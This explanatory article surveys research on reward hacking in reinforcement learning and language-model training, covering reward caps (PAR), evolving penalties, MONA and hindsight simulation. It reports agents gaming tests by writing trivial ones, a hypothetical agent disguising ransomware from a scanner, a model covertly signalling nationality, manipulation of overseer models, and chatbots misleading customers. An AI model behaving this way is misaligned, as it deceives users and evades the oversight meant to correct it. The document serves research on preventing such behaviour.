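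In DoorKey, analyzing the best policy reveals no problem with the reset, because the best policy presses it and then solves the task. Screening has an advantage here because it simulates the training itself, so in principle it could detect that a particular learner stops making progress. It may not do so in DoorKey, however, because it checks one experience at a time, and the failure seems to develop over many presses that each do little harm.

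Toy worlds leave out much of what makes reward hacking hard to prevent. The researchers in both studies knew where the exploit was, so Metoyer could assign it a value and Opryshko and colleagues could build a copy of the world without it. Designers of larger systems often learn of an exploit only after an agent has found it, and may then have no clean data to go back to. The agents in these studies were also small networks with a handful of actions or a few joints to control. They had no knowledge of how their training worked, so the experiments cannot show how a system would behave if it could recognise the check and plan around it.

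Even within the gridworlds, screening was sensitive to changes in appearance. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors on the screen from 1 to 10, without changing the task, the agent detected the exploit less consistently. The reward model had not been trained on worlds that looked like this, and its predictions became inaccurate.

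## Capping the reward model's score in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on human preferences rely on a reward model, which becomes inaccurate on material unlike its training data. Training produces such material, because as the language model learns to score higher, its answers become less like the ones people judged. The reward model's scores then become less reliable, and a cap limits how much the language model can gain by pursuing them.

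### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a base policy that can already answer questions. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the probability of people choosing answer A over answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the policy to raise the scores of its answers, usually with a KL penalty.

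High scores are unreliable partly because of selection. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that each extra point of score then brings V/(V + E) points of quality on average, where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If V is 3 and E is 1, an answer that scores 4 points higher is on average 3 points better. Under these assumptions, pursuing a higher score never makes the policy's answers worse on average.

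Answer quality falls when the policy produces answers that the reward model's training data did not cover. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to keep raising the score as answers get longer, without limit. Gao and colleagues saw policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy kept adding apologies to get the inflated reward until its training collapsed.

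### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking this decline with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

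The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning alike, so their gold scores held up better under optimisation.

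A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, and it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what human judges choose and what people want, since the gold model is correct by definition.

More preference data raises the achievable quality, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The average gain over the base policy is at most

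s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favourable case, p is 1. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit then stops rising once K reaches about 13.3, and the gain cannot exceed 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that to 5.6. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted form of the curve fitted well, with R² between 97% and 99%.

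### Turning a score into a preference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper they have since revised, propose a saturating reward called Preference as Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, the starting model also writes a reference answer. The policy's reward is

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and r_ref its score for the reference. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would choose the policy's answer over the reference. By default, Fu and colleagues average the result over ten reference answers, although one worked about as well.

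| Lead over the reference answer (points) | Reward | Gain from the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.011 |

The fifth point of lead adds about a twentieth as much reward as the first. An exploit that led by 100 points would receive less than 0.01 more reward than an answer that led by 5.

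Fu and colleagues base PAR on the principles that the reward should have a limit and that it should rise quickly at first before levelling off. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the difference between its score and the reference score starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. PAR subtracts the reference score because, under the reward model's formula, only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. If ordinary answers to a prompt scored 4, a sigmoid of the raw score would already be almost flat, and the policy would learn little from that prompt. In the experiments, a sigmoid without a reference did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference.

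The sigmoid levels off gradually, so it is still rising when the scores become unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preference with judgments from a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed closely until the predicted preference passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. At that lead, the sigmoid has 64% of its initial slope. PAR therefore weakens the incentive to pursue unreliable scores but does not remove it.

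### Why one cap failed and another worked

The main comparison used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Fu and colleagues trained the starting model and the reward model on about 33,000 filtered examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After each policy had trained for one pass through the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers.

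| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
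| PAR | 70.8% |

The failed policies were obviously worse. When asked for presentation slides on computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained on the unshaped score strung together technical and aerospace terms with almost no meaning. The policy trained on the clipped score wrote answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. These exploits appeared throughout the policies' ordinary answers, unlike the rare, enormous errors in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case.

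The clipped reward failed completely even though it has a ceiling at every moment. Fu and colleagues do not explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. The cap limits how far a reward can exceed the current average score, and the policy can raise that average indefinitely. Suppose scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 3. An exploit that scores 6 receives a reward of 3, which is still the highest available, so the policy learns to use it more often. Once the average score has risen to 5, the ceiling is 6 and the exploit receives its full score.

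PAR compares each answer with the starting model, which doesn't change during training, so a policy that improves its score moves onto the flat part of the curve and stays there. Fu and colleagues also tried a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The fixed ceiling helped even though it was as abrupt as the one used in clipping, which supports the explanation that clipping failed because its ceiling moved.

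Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but it shrinks the reward as the range of scores widens. If scores have ranged from −2 to 8, each point of score adds 0.1 to the reward. If an exploit then scores 18, each point adds only 0.05 from then on. The policy can still raise its reward by exploiting the score, but by less and less.

Shrinking the reward also makes the KL penalty matter more. Dividing every score by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty by 10. Under PAR, an extra point of score raises the reward by at most a quarter of a point, and by less than a twentieth at a lead of 3 points. Some of the success of both methods may therefore come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. Training on the unshaped score with a proportionally larger penalty would help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the ceiling.

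A fixed ceiling on the reward does not always prevent reward hacking. Fu and colleagues tested a sigmoid shifted to the right, which gives almost no reward until an answer scores about 2 points above the reference and then rises steeply. Increasing the lead from 2 points to 4 adds 0.91 to this reward, compared with 0.10 under PAR. The policy learned slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. The shifted curve has the same maximum as PAR but rises most steeply at high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

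Designers therefore have to decide where the reward should level off. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) sets that point for image generators by scoring real images that have the desired attribute and using those scores to choose a target level. It reduces the reward for further gains as a generated image's score approaches and passes the target. The width of this transition is half the interquartile range of the real images' scores. This keeps the strongest incentive within the range of real examples, although a generated image could still reach that range through an exploit.

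### Steadier training or better aims

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each point in an answer, and uses these estimates to determine which choices to encourage. The critic learns by minimising squared errors, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training and make its estimates unstable. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier under PAR.

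They also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every reward lies between −1 and 1. This bound is weak here because the experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.999, which makes it 1,000,000. The PAR reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, which is a more useful limit.

Later experiments on a different dataset suggest that steadier training accounts for much of the benefit. When Fu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-9B with PPO on the unshaped score, the proxy score rose for a while as the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The proxy score then collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that was only exploiting the reward model would have kept its high score, so the collapse suggests that training broke down. PAR prevented both the reward hacking and the collapse.

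GRPO, another training algorithm, has no critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate of the policy trained on the unshaped score fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR's fell too, but only to about 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy trained on the unshaped score ended slightly ahead, at about 84% compared with 81% for PAR. Fu and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as evidence that PAR helps largely by stabilising the critic.

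GRPO's normalization may also contribute, because the version they used divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two answers, which lead the reference by 4 and 8 points, their PAR rewards are 0.982 and 0.9997. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small difference as large as it would be with the unshaped scores. In larger groups, PAR still has some effect because it changes the relative spacing of the rewards. PAR has no effect on best-of-n sampling with a given reward model, because the sigmoid never changes which answer to a prompt scores highest.

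Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best win rate reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy near that level for longer, so developers can stop when the reward levels off without finding the exact peak. When the researchers extended the Gemma2-2B runs to a second pass through the data, win rates declined under min-max scaling but held steady under PAR.

The evidence is also limited to dialogue tasks and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and language models judged the results. Two authors checked 200 comparisons from one PAR run. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Each agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the examples. The check supports PAR's overall win rate in that run, but it did not cover the competing methods.

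Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no score to cap, because it adjusts the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In Fu and colleagues' experiments it often matched or beat PAR. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, with win rates that follow the same formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

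### Penalising exploits as they appear

If the reward model rates an exploit above a good answer, a cap cannot make the good answer score higher than the exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with Dynalize, a method that looks for exploits during training and penalizes the policy for them. The paper tests Dynalize on counselling and creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

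Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, with labels showing which ones the training is reinforcing. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

r − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered),

where r is the reward model's score. An answer that scores 2 but triggers three penalties receives 0.5, so it loses to a clean answer that scores 1.2. PAR would keep the first answer ahead. Dynalize removes a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

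Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps. On MindEval, a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, training on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, while training with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. On a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100, Dynalize raised the peak from 58.9 to 62.1 and the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. Unlike PAR, Dynalize clearly raised the peak as well as delaying the decline. The two studies used different models, tasks and training algorithms, so their results do not show which method is better.

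Many of the exploits were harmless in a single answer and became a problem through repetition. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually included the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty specifically targeted it. Dynalize can act only after an exploit has appeared in several answers.

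Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the discovered exploits, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair contained a clean answer and one that triggered a penalty. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set (78.6% compared with 78.5%), but the policy still learned to hack it, mostly in different ways. Training over several turns of conversation did not prevent hacking either. Dynalize improved the results in both settings.

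GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations and gave Dynalize leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. These checks make a bias specific to GLM 5.2 less likely, although no human rated the results. The penalties are also a second proxy for answer quality. One discourages repeatedly reassuring a patient that an exercise need not be perfect, but an anxious patient might find that reassurance helpful. Checking every answer adds computation to training, while PAR requires only a reference answer for each prompt.

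PAR and Dynalize could complement each other. A penalty of 0.5 does not offset an exploit that raises an uncapped score by 2 points, and some penalised habits persisted at low rates. Under PAR, an answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5 and no answer can earn more than 1, so the same penalty would cancel any advantage an exploit could gain over a reference-level answer. Neither study tested this combination. The combination would still miss an exploit that the proposing model did not identify as a flaw, and such an exploit could earn close to the maximum reward.

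## Who does the looking ahead when a language model is trained

Ordinary reinforcement learning already gives a language model a kind of look-ahead. When a task takes several steps, training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an action that leads to reward ten steps later becomes more likely. The model does not need an explicit world model, because trial and error builds the look-ahead into the policy. Training can likewise teach a policy to prepare an exploit well before the exploit earns any reward, using a strategy that its designers do not recognise.

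Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed that an overseer do the looking ahead instead of the training algorithm. A group at Princeton University has proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The two groups disagree about whether outcomes should affect the feedback at all.

### Hacks that take several steps

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking single-step when one undesired action, such as flattering a user, earns a high reward by itself. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

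In their example, developers train an agent to make a profit using a computer, and it discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner of outgoing code would catch this. But if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code first so that the scanner misses it. Compressing a file looks harmless and earns nothing by itself, but it lets the agent email the ransomware undetected and make money from it.

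Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. That works only if they can detect the behaviour, which becomes harder as strategies grow longer and less familiar. Farquhar and colleagues therefore looked for a training method that does not depend on detection.

### The overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action aᵢ that an agent takes in state sᵢ should maximise

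r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, it should maximise

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained reward model, another language model or a hand-written rule, but has to judge the action without observing what it leads to. To train a model this way, developers can cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run their usual algorithm on the pieces.

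RLHF is much like MONA when people rate single answers and training gives an answer no credit for what happens later in the conversation. MONA makes a difference in tasks where an early step can affect later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. When an agent trained with MONA takes an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate result of that action and the two rewards for that step, but no later state or reward. Ordinary training also gives the agent an incentive to control later states and rewards, because later rewards count towards the action's value and the diagram therefore has a path from the action through each later state to such a reward. MONA removes these paths by not counting later rewards. Current-reward evaluation is a smaller change, since it fixes the function used to evaluate the future but still gives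 the agent an incentive to influence that future.

The theorem does not protect the approval itself, so an agent can still gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. It also does not guarantee how a model will behave, because habits from earlier training may lead the model to hack even with no incentive to. A myopic agent can also set up a hack by accident, if the first step looks good for other reasons.

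An agent trained on single steps can still follow longer plans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer bases its approval of each action on the return an expert would collect afterwards, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is perfect. For example, if the expert's usual opening leads to a return of 5, and a different opening would let the same expert reach 7, MONA selects the second. These results measure success by the observed reward, so they show that a MONA agent can be competent, but not that the reward is the right one.

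### Writing the tests and then passing them

In their main language-model experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems. For each problem, the model writes ten test cases and then code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The true reward is how well the code does on a separate set of high-quality tests.

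The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose the model can write either ten varied tests or ten trivial ones, all correct, and its code would pass seven of the varied tests or all ten trivial ones. Counting only the main parts of the reward, the varied tests lead to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training credits the first step, writing the tests, with the whole amount and so favours trivial tests, while MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases.

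Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training reached a higher observed reward, but the resulting models wrote code that did worse on the separate tests. Models trained with MONA tried some of the same exploits during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

The change under ordinary training was gradual. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had reduced the obvious errors in the code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was often writing one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned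 its input unchanged. The MONA model submitted code that sorted the list. Sorting takes eight more characters, which added 0.016 points to the length penalty, so the penalty alone made the exploit score higher even though the model could easily have solved the problem.

A cap would not have helped, because the test-quality score and the fraction of tests passed already had a ceiling of 1.

Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers made it artificially worse by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve it. They think the instruction subtly affected what the model explored. The model's starting habits probably mattered for the MONA result too. The scoring didn't reward coverage, so the varied tests must have come largely from the way the model already wrote tests. The scoring could even favour trivial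 tests slightly, since they are easier to get right.

In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications and then judge them from its summaries without considering nationality. With ordinary training it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summaries, and with MONA it did not. An auction experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues expected it to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried several ways of colluding and never settled on one.

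### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues varied the amount of foresight directly in a simulated world. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes into a hole, earning 1 point for each box and losing 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the true reward adds 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, which lets it get both into the hole. Ignoring the step penalty, this earns 2 points but has a true reward of 0.

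The researchers computed policies by value iteration, which works backwards from a chosen number of steps ahead. With a horizon of one step, which is equivalent to MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera, because blocking earns no immediate reward and approval does not favour it. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to hack. Designers could use this to choose a safe horizon only if they knew the length of the shortest exploit.

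The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval contained random noise, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

Neural networks trained with PPO showed the same contrast. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that the original researchers released:

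| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath did not repeat these training runs, so the figures confirm only what is in the released data, not that a new run would give the same result. Heath did reproduce the value-iteration experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. They started PPO from a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch, which supports the claim that MONA changes the agent's incentive.

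However, the approval in these experiments came from a policy that already did the task correctly. The researchers calculated how valuable each state was to that policy and used those values as the overseer's forecast. This tests the incentive argument fairly, but in practice an overseer would rarely have such a policy to consult.

Heath tried to replace it with something an overseer could learn. Two simple classifiers estimated, for each action, the probabilities that the episode would end in the intended behaviour and in hacking. The difference between these probabilities served as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent would get by doing nothing for 50 steps.

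Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings used a single seed. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. The second classifier also has to learn from episodes that someone has identified as hacking, but MONA is supposed to work when nobody can identify them.

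### When approval depends on what happened

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecast in the loan task by checking it against results. They had a frozen model complete the task from each summary, and used the reward for its decision as approval for the summary. The agent being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps, but the agent could still earn more reward by influencing the frozen model.

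They rank ways of producing approval in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Rejects plans that it could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Misses good actions whose use it cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well and so endorse it |
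| Finishes the task itself in a simulator and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real environment | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. The ranking is based mostly on argument, because they tested only a few points on it and left the rest to later work.

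### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, for example, the model could use the second step alone to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. For a very capable agent, a safe step might have to be very small.

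The method also gives up strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Rejecting it would only have made AlphaGo play worse, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling move with a high score could just as easily be an exploit.

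Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They considered those systems too weak, and their uses too unimportant, to need it, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some, because training against a weak monitor can select for failures that it does not catch. Their general advice assumed that developers could detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, so it would not apply to later systems where developers can no longer do so.

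### Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

MONA relies on the overseer's ability to forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a model can corrupt this forecast. When people rate advice straight after receiving it, they are guessing how well it will turn out, and the advice influences their guess. Training on such ratings can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated customer acts on it, and a world model predicts the result. The evaluator gives feedback only after this prediction.

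In simplified form, let U(s) be the benefit to the customer if the true state of the world is s. Immediate feedback approximates

Σ b(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the evaluator gives to s after the conversation. Hindsight simulation replaces it with

Σ w(s) U(s),

where w(s) is the world model's probability, which it forms without seeing the conversation. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one model is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not. The true chance is 30%, so the purchase is worth −0.4 on average. A chatbot that exaggerates might raise the customer's confidence to 95%, and the expected value on which the customer bases an immediate rating to 0.9. With hindsight simulation the value stays at −0.4 whatever the chatbot claims. Even if the world model were mistaken about the 30%, exaggeration would not change the mistake.

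Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback comes closer to the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. With N steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum return of 10. An inaccurate simulator adds errors that this formula does not include.

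### The shopping chatbot

To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features each, but the customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. A large open model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcomes and chose which of two stores had given better service. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

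The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77. In the main version, called partial hindsight, customers learn only whether the product they bought meets their requirement.

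The table shows results for the small model Llama-2-7B after training with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. In one conversation, a similarly trained chatbot told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although its listing did not specify the resolution. Training with hindsight made the average utility positive, though still far below the maximum of 1. Using a much weaker simulator reduced this gain only slightly, which fits the argument that a simulator's errors do limited harm if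 the chatbot cannot influence them.

With DPO, immediate feedback lowered utility to −0.51, and partial hindsight again raised it, to 0.18. Immediate feedback did more harm under PPO, where the chatbot keeps generating new answers during training.

Training on shopping also changed scores on unrelated tests. On a set of tasks about false or invented statements, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

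Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, using answers the chatbot had written in advance. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
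| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they did not predict the difference in utility. The purchases were hypothetical and ten scenarios is a small sample, but the difference is large. In a separate check on ten training scenarios, the simulated customer always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people.

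A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot described the $950 model as the only suitable one and did not mention the other. The customer bought a dishwasher with adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome revealed no problem, although the true utility was only 0.81. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tried giving the evaluator all the information, but this is seldom possible outside a simulation.

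### Keeping outcomes out or bringing them in

MONA keeps the results of an action out of the feedback on it, while hindsight simulation adds predicted results. Farquhar and colleagues classify the problem the Princeton work addresses, a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, as single-step hacking. They warn that hindsight feedback can lead to multi-step hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they consider it safer to use foresight and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving evaluators better tools.

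Each group's experiments expose a weakness in the other's method. In the shopping task, an overseer who asked customers to predict how useful an answer would be would get the same inflated ratings that led the chatbot to mislead customers. MONA's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent keeps its incentive to control the approval. In the loan task, approval based on a simulated decision taught the agent to manipulate the model that made the decision. The simulated customer in the Princeton experiments is also a frozen model that acts on what the agent writes, so the agent could learn to manipulate it too.

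The shopping task does not test that danger well, because the chatbot cannot change the outcome it will be judged on. A television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts. An agent that writes its own tests or moves boxes in front of cameras can change how its results appear, and an accurate simulation would then show the evaluator what convincingly looks like success.

Some of the benefit of hindsight may also come from information rather than timing. An evaluator with hindsight learns whether the television has 8K, which the customer giving immediate feedback never finds out. An overseer with the product table could catch the same lie immediately, without simulating a purchase, and MONA would permit that. Liang and colleagues did not compare hindsight with immediate feedback from a better-informed evaluator.

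Both methods base the reward on a prediction that the agent cannot influence. Farquhar and colleagues address influence through the agent's earlier actions, and Liang and colleagues address influence through its words. Both methods also improve real results while lowering the measured score. MONA lowered the observed reward in the coding task, and hindsight cut the simulated customers' satisfaction by more than half.

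Developers could in principle use the two together, since MONA determines which rewards an action is credited with and hindsight simulation determines what an evaluator sees. When the chatbot gives advice in a single answer, it takes no later step that training could exploit, and the remaining risk is that it learns to steer the simulated customer. The human study is somewhat reassuring, because the chatbot trained with hindsight also led real people to better purchases. The conflict remains for longer tasks, and neither group has trained an agent with both methods.

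## Language-model agents that simulate an action before taking it

Approval and hindsight simulation shape what a model learns during training. After training, an agent's weights stay fixed, but wrong results in a feedback loop can still lead it further from its real task with every turn. The agent can also use look-ahead at this stage to reject actions with bad predicted outcomes.

### Wrong tests in a coding loop

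*COBALT* measures how far wrong feedback can mislead coding agents. An agent reads a problem and writes a program. The environment runs the program on four public tests and shows the agent one that it failed, and the agent revises its work, for up to eight further turns. Hidden tests check whether the program is correct. For each of 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests. A correct program then fails those two tests and passes the other two, so the failure shown to the agent always comes from a wrong test.

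The public tests are the proxy, and the hidden tests represent the true reward. The table shows the percentage of correct programs at each turn.

| Model | First attempt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |

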